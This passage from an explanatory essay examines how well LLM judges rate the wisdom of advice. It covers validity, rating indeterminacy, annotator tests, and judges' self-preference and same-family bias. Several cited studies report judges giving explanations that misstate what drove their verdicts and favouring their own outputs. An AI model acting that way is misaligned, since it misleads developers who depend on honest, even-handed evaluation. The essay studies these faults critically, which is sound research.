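2. The judge model's ratings match people's ratings.
3. Therefore, the judge model gives higher ratings to wiser advice.

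Agreement studies test only whether a model's ratings match people's, not whether the ratings measure what they are supposed to measure, which psychologists call validity. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgments. They think this may not adequately test the moral reasoning that models need in real use.

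The conclusion can be false even when both premises are roughly true. Let a be the correlation between people's ratings and wisdom, and b the correlation between the judge's ratings and people's. The correlation between the judge's ratings and wisdom can then be as low as

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If a and b are both 0.7, this worst case is 0.49 − 0.51, or just below zero. That could happen if people's ratings depended about equally on wisdom and warmth, and the judge's depended only on warmth. The judge's ratings would then agree fairly well with people's but be unrelated to wisdom. If the judge's departures from people's ratings are unrelated to wisdom, the correlation is ab, or 0.49. With a and b at 0.9, the worst case is 0.62. A developer can measure b, but measuring a would require an independent measure of wisdom, which nobody has.

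### What people reward in advice

People often rate a model's moral advice above an expert's. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* describes a study in which Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas with that of Appiah, the *New York Times* ethicist. The 900 raters, recruited online, found GPT-4o's advice "more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct".

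A judge model that preferred GPT-4o's advice to Appiah's would agree with these raters, but the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that they are a good standard. He told the magazine that someone who reads a dilemma quickly might have legitimate trouble accepting an answer that Appiah reached after long thought. He called it "wrongheaded" to assume that the average judgment of crowd workers is more reliable than Appiah's.

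Marcus's objection is a good reason to distrust the ratings, but it doesn't show that Appiah's advice was wiser. Haste may not explain the whole result either. In a separate study, a team that included Christian Terwiesch of the Wharton School had university students, ethics experts and 100 online raters judge advice from GPT-4 and Appiah, and found no significant difference in how valuable people thought the advice was. Terwiesch pointed out that a persuasive adviser can also persuade people that its advice is good, a problem that applies to careful readers too.

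Some evidence suggests that style affects such ratings. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without knowing whether GPT-4 or a person had written them. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a peer-reviewed reply, attributes the apparent superiority of the model's answers to their style. It also points out that the human answers came from undergraduates, whose answers are much easier to beat than Appiah's.

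Beliefs about who wrote an answer may also affect how people rate it. In *The Moral Turing Test* (2024), 230 people preferred models' moral assessments to human ones, yet agreed less with assessments they believed a machine had written. They may have marked answers down because they suspected a machine, or suspected a machine because they disliked the answer. In the first case, a judge model trained to match their ratings could learn to penalise text that sounds machine-written, whatever its advice.

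Raters with relevant experience avoid some of these problems. In *When AI Gives Advice*, teachers, counsellors and other advice-givers compared two popular Reddit comments with replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 for each of 50 posts from a forum on self-discipline. They preferred both models' replies to the top-rated comment, and the gap grew when they considered long-term benefit. But they rated GPT-4o above GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, where GPT-5 did slightly better.

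It is hard to tell whether GPT-4o gave better advice or just had a more likeable manner. The researchers included it because many users had asked OpenAI to bring it back after GPT-5 launched, some of them citing its tone. Raters scored the replies on six statements about effectiveness, clarity, support, personal fit, the balance between pleasing and objectivity, and whether they would return to the same adviser. Like the helpfulness criteria in *TrustJudge*, these statements leave out the interests of anyone but the person being advised. In a second study, the researchers revised the advice using experts' suggestions. The revisions made it less sycophantic, but raters did not consistently prefer it. People can therefore notice that advice is less flattering without liking it more. They can also miss a fault they have been told to look for, as the lay raters in Chi and colleagues' study did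 with endorsements.

### Can people rate the parts of wisdom instead?

A developer could have people score advice for the skills that wisdom researchers have identified, such as intellectual humility, instead of asking which advice they prefer. The philosopher Swartwood argues in *Can we measure practical wisdom?* (2020) that such measures miss practical wisdom, which he defines as the understanding that lets someone reliably make excellent decisions about how to live.

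Swartwood starts from areas where researchers can measure expertise. A chess expert is someone who reliably wins against strong opponents. Tournament ratings record who does, so researchers can check other measures against them. Tests of picking the best move in a given position predict the ratings well, while memory tests predict them weakly at best. Without a record of wins, nobody could have known which test to trust. Swartwood then imagines a game called Mess, played with chess pieces, in which the winner is whoever has the most coherent and pleasing strategy. Because people disagree widely about which strategies those are, nobody could check whether a test of skill at Mess worked.

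Swartwood's example from teaching is closer to what a judge of advice does. In one large study, trained raters watched videos of lessons and scored teachers on good practices such as engaging students and giving quality feedback. The scores did not correlate significantly with how much the students learned. He reports that student evaluations are also a poor measure, because students favour teachers for irrelevant features such as attractiveness and an easy workload. The video scores may have failed because the value of a practice depends on context. A critical remark can push one student to think harder and crush another. Similarly, a list of further questions may help someone who has a month to decide about the job abroad but be useless to someone who must answer tonight.

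Swartwood describes practical wisdom as a grasp of what one ought to do, all things considered, in a particular situation. Success in chess means winning, but nobody has a similarly clear account of success in practical wisdom. So he concludes that we can't be confident that existing measures capture practical wisdom or its components. At most, they capture qualities that a wise person needs but an unwise person may also have.

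One of his cases shows how this could happen. Maryam, a teacher, suspects that her friend's three-year-old son is autistic. The friend distrusts psychologists and has made clear that she doesn't want Maryam's views. Maryam can list everyone's perspective, admit that she might be wrong and look for a compromise, but she must still decide how much her friend's aversion matters when early help could do so much for the boy. One adviser could tell her to speak up and another to stay silent, and both could score full marks for humility and perspective-taking.

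Wisdom researchers have a reasonable answer. Swartwood quotes Oakes, Brienza, Elnakouri and Grossmann (2018), who agree that the principles of wise reasoning do not necessarily point to a single solution, but describe them as a framework for working through a situation and understanding it more accurately. If wisdom is a set of strategies for problems that calculation can't solve, as Johnson and colleagues hold, it makes sense to score how well someone uses the strategies, because such problems have no list of correct decisions to score against.

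Grossmann and colleagues (2010) also checked their raters' scores for wise reasoning against expert opinion, by having wisdom researchers and professional counsellors rank people's responses. This comparison is useful, but it is another test of agreement, so Swartwood's doubt applies to the experts' rankings too.

Swartwood's argument shows that we shouldn't assume a link between these skills and good decisions, but it doesn't rule one out, and he even calls the wise reasoning approach the most promising account of the reasoning that wisdom requires. If he is right that the skills are necessary but not sufficient, a low score is more informative to a developer than a high one. Advice that ignores the partner entirely is probably unwise, but mentioning the partner's view doesn't make advice wise. A low score can still mislead, because a wise person can give good advice in one sentence without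 displaying any of the skills.

### The same ranking with different scores

Whatever human ratings are worth, it is also harder than it looks to show that a judge matches them. A correlation can be high even when a judge is consistently too generous, like the judge of Igbo culture described earlier. It can also be high when a judge exaggerates, as in this invented example with four pieces of advice:

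| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's average | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Judge | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The judge's scores have a correlation above 0.99 with people's scores, but they differ by at least 0.6 points on every answer. If a developer released only advice that scored 3.5 or more, one of these answers would pass on people's scores and two would pass on the judge's.

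Similarly, models' moral ratings can correlate closely with people's and still differ from them. According to *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), Dillion and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated with people's at 0.95. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a later study, led by Matthew Grizzard, in which GPT-4o and an older OpenAI model predicted how people would rate 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The researchers compared the predictions with average ratings from 940 people. The correlation was again high, but the predictions clearly differed from people's ratings in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral actions as better than people did, and bad actions as worse.

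The models also used few distinct scores. One used nine across the 60 situations and the other 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. Averaging probably explains some of this difference, because an average over many people can fall anywhere between the points of a scale. But the models gave identical scores to situations that people saw as very different. A judge that did this with advice might fail to separate two versions of an adviser model even when people could.

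These studies are about actions, so applying their results to advice is an extrapolation. The 0.95 may also be partly due to easy items, since the 464 scenarios ranged from yelling at a server to harming another person.

### Answers with more than one reasonable score

Even an exact match can mislead if the human score is only one of several that a careful rater could have given. Suppose a rubric asks whether advice takes the partner's interests seriously, and the advice is "Ask your partner what it would take for them to come with you." One rater says yes, because it tells the user to consult the partner. Another says no, because it treats the move as settled and the partner as an obstacle. Both have read the advice carefully, and either might admit that the other's answer is reasonable.

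Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this condition rating indeterminacy. It differs from ordinary disagreement because a single rater can think more than one rating is correct. It arises when an item lacks context or the criterion is vague, and both are common with advice. Researchers usually hide it by asking each person for one rating and combining the ratings into a "gold" label, which they treat as the right answer.

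This can select the wrong judge. Suppose people rate 100 pieces of advice on the question about the partner. Only one rating is reasonable for 60 of them, but both yes and no are reasonable for the other 40. When people must choose, they say yes to all 40.

Judge X recognises the same 40 answers as open and agrees with people on the other 60. But when it must choose, it answers no for the open ones. Judge Y never recognises that an answer is open. It answers yes for all 40 and gets 15 of the 60 clear answers wrong.

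| Agreement with people | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| When raters must pick one rating | 60% | 85% |
| When raters list every reasonable rating | 100% | 45% |

A developer who asks for a single rating will choose judge Y, although judge X reads advice better. If the developer wants to review any advice that a reasonable reader might take as dismissing the partner, judge X can find all 40 of the open cases, while judge Y finds none.

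Guerdan and colleagues studied this problem with eight commercial models and 11 rating tasks. In one task, the models rated whether online comments were toxic. Mistral Small ranked first when the researchers compared the sets of ratings that people and models considered reasonable, but seventh when each rater had to pick one rating. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first on the single ratings, but its decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's. Newer models have replaced both, but better models wouldn't remove the problem, because it comes from how researchers collect the human ratings.

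Collecting more single ratings doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose 50% of raters think only yes is reasonable, 20% think only no is, and 30% would accept both. If the last group splits evenly, the result is 65% yes and 35% no. A group in which 65% accept only yes and 35% accept only no gives the same result. Guerdan and colleagues prove that researchers can recover what raters think from single ratings only if the instructions tell raters what to do when several ratings fit. One simple fix is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both yes and no are reasonable.

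### Could the judge replace one of the raters?

Researchers also need to decide how much agreement is enough. People disagree with each other, so it would be unfair to expect a judge to match all of them. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the judge with each human rater in turn. Their test works as follows:

1. At least three people and the judge model rate the same answers, ideally 50 to 100 of them.
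2. The researcher sets one person aside and measures how close that person's rating of each answer is to the ratings of the remaining people. The researcher does the same for the judge. If the remaining people give an answer a 4 and a 5, a judge that gives it a 4 is closer than a person who gives it a 2.
3. The researcher counts how often the judge is at least as close as the person, and how often the person is at least as close as the judge. These might be 72 and 65 out of 100 answers. They add up to more than 100 because ties count for both.
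4. A statistical test checks whether the judge's share is higher than the person's share minus an allowance. The allowance reflects the lower cost of using a model, and is typically 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts. If the judge's share is significantly higher, the judge wins against that person.
5. The researcher repeats this for every person and corrects for the number of tests, since running many tests makes a lucky win more likely.
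6. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

With 72 and 65 out of 100, the judge would win comfortably. The test is clearly better than an arbitrary cut-off for kappa because it accounts for disagreement between people. But it measures how well the judge represents the group, so if all the raters prefer advice that flatters the user, a judge that prefers it too will pass.

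Many judges fail even this test of agreement. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version that also works when different people rate different answers. It replaces one of the human ratings of each answer with the judge's and checks whether agreement within the group falls by more than a small margin. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations drawn from 18 models and 20 datasets, or 95 with the best prompt for each. The datasets cover general tasks in text, images, audio and video. Success depended mainly on the task, so a developer can't assume a judge that passes on one kind of rating will also pass on wisdom.

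Omar and colleagues recommend their test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that there may be no shared view for a judge to match. In Chi and colleagues' study, lay raters' agreement on endorsement was only 0.08. That figure comes from a different measure of agreement, but it suggests that passing the test with such raters would mean little. Omar and colleagues also warn that a judge can pass while disagreeing with a minority of raters. If two raters out of ten notice that a reply presents a guess about the partner as fact, a judge that sides with the other eight will look like a good replacement for human raters, even though the two may well be wiser.

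A judge can also pass a test of agreement with people on one kind of text and fail it on another. In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) applied Calderon and colleagues' test to exam answers in German law. They selected 45 answers, 15 written by people alone, 15 by people with AI help, and 15 by models. Three reviewers graded each answer without knowing its source, and the person who had set the task also graded it. On human-written answers, two of the six judge models, GPT-5.4-mini and Opus 4.7, did well enough to replace a reviewer.

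The researchers then checked whether the judge or the reviewer came closer to the task-setter's grade. GPT-5.4-mini beat three of the five reviewers on human-written answers but none on model-written answers. All six judges did worse on model-written answers than on human-written ones.

This matters for advice because a judge of adviser models reads only model-written text. A judge that did well on people's own accounts of conflicts, as the best models did in the study by Stavropoulos and colleagues, could still do badly on advice from a chatbot. Nagl and colleagues note that fluent legal writing can hide a missing step of reasoning, and fluent advice might do the same. But their study didn't test whether fluency caused the drop.

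The evidence is also thin, because each reviewer graded only 7 to 21 of the answers in the test, far fewer than Calderon and colleagues recommend. With five reviewers, the winning rate can move only in steps of 0.2. GPT-5.4-mini passed, but the 95% confidence interval for its winning rate runs from 0.15 to 0.95. A judge can also fail because there is too little data for it to win. But the correlation between the judge's and the reviewers' grades was also lower on model-written answers, at 0.64 compared with 0.76, so the small sample probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

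### Are a judge's stated reasons its real ones?

Judge models often give a reason with their verdict, but that reason may not be what led to the verdict. A judge might pick answer B for its length or tone and then say it chose B "because it admits what it does not know". A developer who used this reason to check whether the judge was looking at the right things might wrongly conclude that it had recognised intellectual humility.

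Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether judges' explanations depend on the text or on irrelevant labels. They had a language model summarise a document twice, giving the same content in different words. In one version of the test, they labelled one summary as a language model's and the other as an older summarising program's. In the other versions, they swapped the labels or left them out. The summaries stayed the same, so these changes should not have affected the verdict or explanation of a judge that relied on the text.

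The judges changed both their verdicts and their explanations depending on the labels, and the explanations changed substantially even when the verdict stayed the same. In another test, the researchers showed the judges false labels, asked for a verdict, and then revealed the true labels. The judges changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases. Telling them to work through accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding made almost no difference. A rubric may therefore make a judge's explanation look more principled without making it a more accurate account of how the judge reached its verdict.

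Another procedure worked much better. Judges first wrote notes on each criterion and cited the passages that supported them. They could not edit these notes afterwards, and had to base their scores on the notes alone. With this procedure, judges changed their verdicts in only 5% to 22% of cases after the true labels appeared. They also recognised more often that the two summaries were equally good, calling a tie in 82% to 94% of cases, whereas they almost never did so when they gave a direct verdict without any labels.

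These results come from five small open models that judged summaries, and the researchers report no confidence intervals. Larger judges may behave differently, and advice is more open to interpretation than a summary. The researchers say that ignoring irrelevant labels is necessary but not sufficient for a trustworthy explanation. A judge could ignore the labels and still misreport which part of the text decided its verdict.

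A developer can test a judge's stated reason more directly by editing the advice. If the judge gives humility as its reason for preferring answer B, the developer can delete only the opening sentence, in which the adviser admits not knowing how firm "cannot relocate" is. If the shorter version gets the same score and the judge still cites its humility, the explanation is not a reliable guide to what the judge rewards.

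## Do judges favour advice from themselves and related models?

Who wrote the advice may also affect a judge's verdict, even if the judge doesn't mention it in its stated reasons. Suppose a developer asks a model to compare the model's own answer about the job abroad with a rival's, and it picks its own. The model may be biased, or its answer may be better. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers higher than their quality warrants. Same-family preference is a judge's tendency to overrate answers from models that share its developer or lineage. To measure either tendency, researchers need some estimate of the answers' quality.

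These invented figures show the difficulty. Model J and two rivals write advice on the same dilemmas, and three kinds of rater compare J's answers with each rival's:

| Share of comparisons that J's advice wins | Against rival 1 | Against rival 2 |
|---|---|---|
| J is the judge | 72% | 58% |
| A neutral model is the judge | 71% | 50% |
| People are the judges | 70% | 45% |

J votes for itself more often against rival 1 than against rival 2, but the other raters agree with it there, so there is little sign of bias. Against rival 2, J's figure is 8 points above the neutral model's and 13 points above the human one. Either gap could be the right measure of J's bias. The neutral model may share some of J's tastes, such as a liking for tidy steps, in which case 8 points is too low. Or people may have missed something that both models noticed, in which case 13 points is too high. We can't tell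 which, because there is no answer key to check the votes against.

### Comparing the judge with a quality reference

Early experiments tested whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, trained models on a small number of examples to pick out their own summaries. Across versions of this training, models' preference for their own summaries rose linearly with their ability to recognise them. The paper presents this as initial evidence that recognition causes the preference.

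Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) objected in *Beyond the Surface* that the usual measures don't separate bias from quality, since a judge that writes good answers should often prefer its own. They took the share of comparisons in which a judge picked its own answer and subtracted the share in which that answer won a majority vote of three models unrelated to the judges (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3).

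On open-ended requests, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The reference gave Qwen's answers 54.5%, so Qwen slightly underrated its own answers. Without the subtraction, Qwen would have appeared to favour itself, because Llama gave Qwen's answers only 50.0%.

Smaller models appeared to be much more biased. Against the same Llama model, the smallest Qwen2.5, with 0.5 billion parameters, exceeded the reference by 41.7 points, while the 14-billion-parameter version exceeded it by 2.1. But the reference is uncertain. Chen and colleagues compared it with human choices on 100 requests and found 74% agreement (a kappa of about 0.43), so a gap of two or three points could easily come from errors in the reference.

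### Separating authorship from quality

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human scores as the reference and estimated self-preference and same-family preference together. Nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, answered 596 prompts and then scored all 5,364 answers. Three trained people also scored each answer. The scores covered six qualities, such as helpfulness and completeness. The researchers then fitted this equation:

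judge's score = α + δ + β × human score + γ × own + λ × family + η + error

Here α is a constant, δ is the judge's general generosity, and β is how strongly its scores follow the human ones. The term "own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so γ is the bonus for its own answers. The term "family" is 1 if a related model other than the judge itself wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so λ is the bonus for related models. η adjusts for the quality being scored. In the researchers' illustration, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. If two answers both have a human score of 0.5, the judge gives the other model's answer 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and its own 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65.

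The two GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers (positive γ). The older Claude models showed almost no such preference, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down (negative γ). GPT and Claude judges also favoured related models, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, at around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0, but they were about as large as the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they could determine which of the two ranked higher.

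This method doesn't make a judge that scores at random look biased, because that judge's β and γ would both be close to zero. The method's weak point is the human scores. The raters' agreement beyond chance averaged only 0.28 on Krippendorff's alpha, partly because most scores were high. When human scores are noisy, the equation underestimates β and can count some of a strong model's real quality as a bonus for authorship. This might explain part of the result for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were among the strongest models, but it is a poor explanation for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was weaker and also had a positive γ. The results were also similar when the researchers replaced the human scores with those of unrelated models.

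### How much remains after allowing for judge errors

Comparing win rates can make a poor judge look biased towards itself, a problem that the regression mostly avoids. If a very weak model's answers deserve to win 8% of the time, but the model judges by picking between two answers at random, it will vote for itself 50% of the time. That is 42 points too often, even though the model doesn't favour its own answers.

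In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (January 2026), Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues separated self-preference from a judge's general tendency to vote for losing answers. They took questions on which the judge's own answer had lost to another model's, according to an answer key or neutral judges, and measured how often the judge still voted for its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with a third model's answer that had also lost, and measured again. They counted only the excess for the judge's own answers as self-preference. If a judge votes for its own losing answers 38% of the time and for other models' losing answers 33% of the time, the excess is 5 percentage points.

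They applied this control to four earlier experiments, with 37,448 comparisons, and concluded that judge error accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. About half of the earlier results lost statistical significance. However, the 89.6% is an average of percentage reductions, many of which exceeded 100% because the judge voted for its own losing answers less often than for other models'. In the average, these judges offset others that were still clearly biased.

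The control also changed which models looked worst. These are the results for Qwen2.5 judges on open-ended requests, using the answers that Chen and colleagues had released:

| Size of judge (billions of parameters) | Votes for its own losing answers | Excess over other models' losing answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
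| 14 | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32 | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest judge voted roughly at random, which probably explains most of the 41.7 points in the earlier study. The largest judge made far fewer mistakes, but it voted for its own losing answers about twice as often as for other models' losing answers. A developer who picks a larger judge will probably get fewer errors, but a larger share of them may favour the judge's own answers.

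Some of this trend could come from the replacements. A strong model may lose by less than a weak one, so a fair judge would vote for the strong model's losing answers more often. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only replacements from models of similar overall ability. The results were consistent with the main ones, but less precise. The control can also hide same-family preference, because a judge that favours itself and related models equally will show no excess preference for its own answers when a related model supplies the replacement.

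When the researchers repeated the test on news summaries like those Panickssery and colleagues had used, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo voted for their own losing summaries 18 to 23 points less often than for other models' losing summaries. This is a good reason not to assume that judges prefer their own summaries in ordinary use. It doesn't refute the link between recognition and preference, because the evidence for that link came from models with special training.

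### Self-preference when the judge has a rubric

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested whether 12 judges favoured their own answers when grading with a rubric. A rubric may seem to leave less room for favouritism, because the judge only has to decide whether an answer meets each criterion. The study started with criteria that a program can check, such as "no commas" in a text or a test that code must pass. For each judge, it divided the rate at which the judge wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed the failures of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

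On the writing instructions, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it. On code, GPT-5's ratio was about 20. 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct, and a ratio of two small error rates can be very large. Still, difficulty alone doesn't explain the high ratio. When the researchers grouped the coding problems by how hard they were to judge, GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and zero in the easiest.

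Their second test, which used HealthBench, is the closest of these studies to advice. HealthBench contains 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 criteria, which cover the tone of a reply as well as its accuracy. Programs cannot check most of these criteria, so the reference was a majority vote of five judges from different model families. Six of the 12 judges had ratios clearly above 1, and four were clearly below. Adjusted for each judge's general leniency, the results showed that GPT-5 gave itself between 4 and 5 extra points out of 100, and Google's small Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11. Gemma 3 4B also gave its two larger relatives about 8 and 6 extra points. Meta's Llama judges showed no clear preference for themselves or each other.

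Self-preference was stronger on communication and emergency referrals than on accuracy, and stronger on criteria that describe a fault than on those that describe a merit. A rubric for advice about the job abroad might include the fault "presents a guess about the partner's motives as fact". If the medical results carry over, a judge would be more likely to miss this fault in its own advice than in an unrelated model's. Judges also favoured themselves much more in pairwise comparisons than when they used a rubric, at least on the writing instructions.

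### Crossing judge and adviser families

In *Play Favorites*, judges' preference for related models depended on the family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) examined this preference more directly with four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). Each family answered 194 open-ended prompts. A judge from each family then compared all six pairs of answers to each prompt, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge scored its own answers, so the results concern only same-family preference.

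They first show how a natural calculation goes wrong. A family's support is its average result, where a win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 0.620 and the other three families an average of 0.460, which suggests a bias of 0.160. The Yi judge gave Yi answers 0.497 and the others 0.501, which suggests none. But Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest, so the calculation mostly measures quality. The researchers instead kept the answers fixed and changed the judge:

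| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 |

All four families got more support from their own judge, by an average of 6.7 percentage points. Yi's judge was about as partial as Qwen's. The researchers calculated the differences before rounding.

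Two people who didn't know which model had written which answer also compared some of the pairs. Accounting for their verdicts barely changed the effect. But they agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs, so they may have missed smaller differences in quality.

Judge error could still explain part of the result. A judge that chose at random would give every family 0.5, which is almost exactly what the Yi judge gave Yi. The Yi judge's apparent favour for its own family may therefore partly reflect a failure to notice weak answers. Random voting can't explain the Gemma result, because it can move a score towards 0.5 but not past it, and the Gemma judge gave Gemma answers more than half of the support while the other judges gave them less than half. Same-family preference is probably real in at least some of these models, though its size is less certain than it appears from the table.

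This experiment used 2024 models from only four families. Removing the Qwen judge lowered the average from 6.7 points to 3.7. A developer shouldn't assume that a current judge has the same bias, or any bias at all.

### Familiar text, shared style and shared training

One proposed explanation is that judges favour text that is more familiar to them. A language model assigns a probability to each token based on the preceding text, so researchers can measure how predictable an answer is to a judge. Awuni and colleagues found that judges assigned about twice the probability per token to text from their own model family as to text from unrelated models. A judge's odds of supporting an answer were about 35% higher for a related model's answer than for an unrelated model's, but only about 12% higher after the researchers adjusted for predictability.

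The drop doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference. An answer might be predictable because it is clear and well organised, and a judge might reasonably prefer it for those qualities. To test the cause, a researcher would have to change how predictable an answer is without changing how good it is. If familiarity matters, it is a particular risk for advice, since a judge might undervalue a wise suggestion just because models seldom make it.

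Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same attractive or humorous style and then repeated the comparison. The bias of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2 in one pair of models, and that of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 8.4 points to 5.9 in another. The wording therefore seems to cause some of the measured preference. The rest may come from the answers' content, or from judge errors that the win rates don't separate from bias.

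Shared training can also make models' preferences more similar. Chen and colleagues trained a Llama model and a Qwen model on the same 200,000 conversations. Their biases were 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the versions that their developers had trained on different data. The researchers suggest that models with the same training write and judge more alike. But two judges with similar preferences may still favour the same kind of advice over a third adviser's, and comparing the two with each other would not reveal this.

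A related problem, preference leakage, can arise when a developer uses one model to write training examples for an adviser and then uses the same model, or a related one, as the judge. Pombal and colleagues cite Li and colleagues (2025), who found that judges can favour models trained on text the judges had generated. Suppose a start-up trains a small adviser on thousands of GPT-written replies to dilemmas and then has a GPT model compare it with a rival. The adviser has learned to write like the judge, even though it has a different name and developer.

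### What happens when the judge is told who wrote the answer

Advice contains both ideas and wording, and a judge could recognise or favour either. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in wording by having ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, choose story ingredients from the same list of 200 sentences. Each model made 30 selections of 20 sentences, and the models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. The choices alone were distinctive enough for a simple program to identify the model 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

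Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but most of the other judges also rated its selections highly. The researchers then adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, and left out two judges that gave nearly the same scores to everything. After these changes, the average self-preference was 0.003 points (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.06). However, self-preference varied substantially between judges in an analysis that allowed it to differ, so some may favour their own choices while others mark them down.

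The researchers then told the judges, sometimes falsely, that a selection was "your own" or came from "another language model". The same selection scored 0.43 points higher when labelled as the judge's own than when labelled as another model's. Compared with their scores for unlabelled selections, eight of the ten judges gave higher scores when the selection was labelled as their own, and eight gave lower scores when it was labelled as another model's. GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for selections labelled as another model's, while Claude Opus 4.7 only raised its scores for those labelled as its own.

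The true author made no difference here, largely because the researchers had chosen pairs of selections that each judge had already scored almost equally without labels. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that real authorship doesn't matter, though it is good evidence that labels do.

A repeat of the labelled test used 90 research proposals that the same models had written and another model had edited to make the style more uniform. The "your own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by about 0.1. Such a label on advice might likewise raise scores for insight and lower them for practicality, though nobody tested that.

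### Do judges prefer machine-written advice to human advice?

The experiments by Chen, Roytburg, Awuni, Pombal and their colleagues compare models with other models, so they can't show whether a judge would favour a chatbot over a counsellor. If judges prefer familiar text, they might favour the chatbot, since they may find most model-written text more predictable than a person's. But this is an extrapolation, and a human answer can be predictable too.

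Evidence about labels suggests the opposite preference. Chae and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Marioriyad and colleagues in which judges ranked text highest when it was labelled as written by an expert, then by a human, then by a language model, and lowest when its origin was labelled unknown. They also cite a 2026 study by Sun and colleagues in which judges gave more attention to the label than to the content. A judge could therefore favour machine-written advice when the author isn't identified and human advice when the author is.

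Past comparisons between chatbots and human advisers can't settle the question either, since people often preferred the chatbots too. A useful test would follow the design of Awuni and colleagues and treat human advisers as one more family. It would give model judges and human judges the same dilemmas, hide who wrote the advice, and compare how often each group chose the human advice. The test would work best with advice from people with relevant experience, since a judge may have good reasons to prefer a chatbot's advice to a hurried amateur's.

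### What these findings say about wisdom

Results from tasks with a known answer show that self-preference can be a real error, because an answer key or a program reveals when a judge makes a mistake in its own favour. Roytburg and colleagues used mathematics, coding and multiple-choice tests, and Pombal and colleagues used writing and coding criteria. However, the size of self-preference on a coding test is weak evidence of its size on advice.

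Open-ended requests are closer to advice, but researchers who use them define bias as a departure from human raters or from a panel of other models. Their results support the claim that a judge favours its family more than other judges do, but don't show that it does so more than the wisdom of the advice warrants. Spiliopoulou and colleagues also left out requests they considered overly subjective, such as "Tell me a joke", and that criterion might exclude many personal dilemmas.

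Bias is also harder to define when models are judging wisdom. Suppose a model thinks a wise adviser asks questions first. It will write something like answer B and prefer answer B to answer A. A human counsellor with the same view would do the same, and few people would call that favouritism. The model would be biased if it applied its standard unevenly, for example by crediting itself for humility but not crediting another model for the same words.

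A developer can test for that kind of unevenness without settling what wisdom is. Human raters first pair answers by the judge with equally humble answers by an unrelated model. The judge then scores both for humility, with their authorship hidden. If it consistently scores its own answers higher, that is evidence of self-preference, provided the raters matched the answers well. Finding out whether the judge's standard is a good one requires different evidence.

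### Do the usual remedies work?

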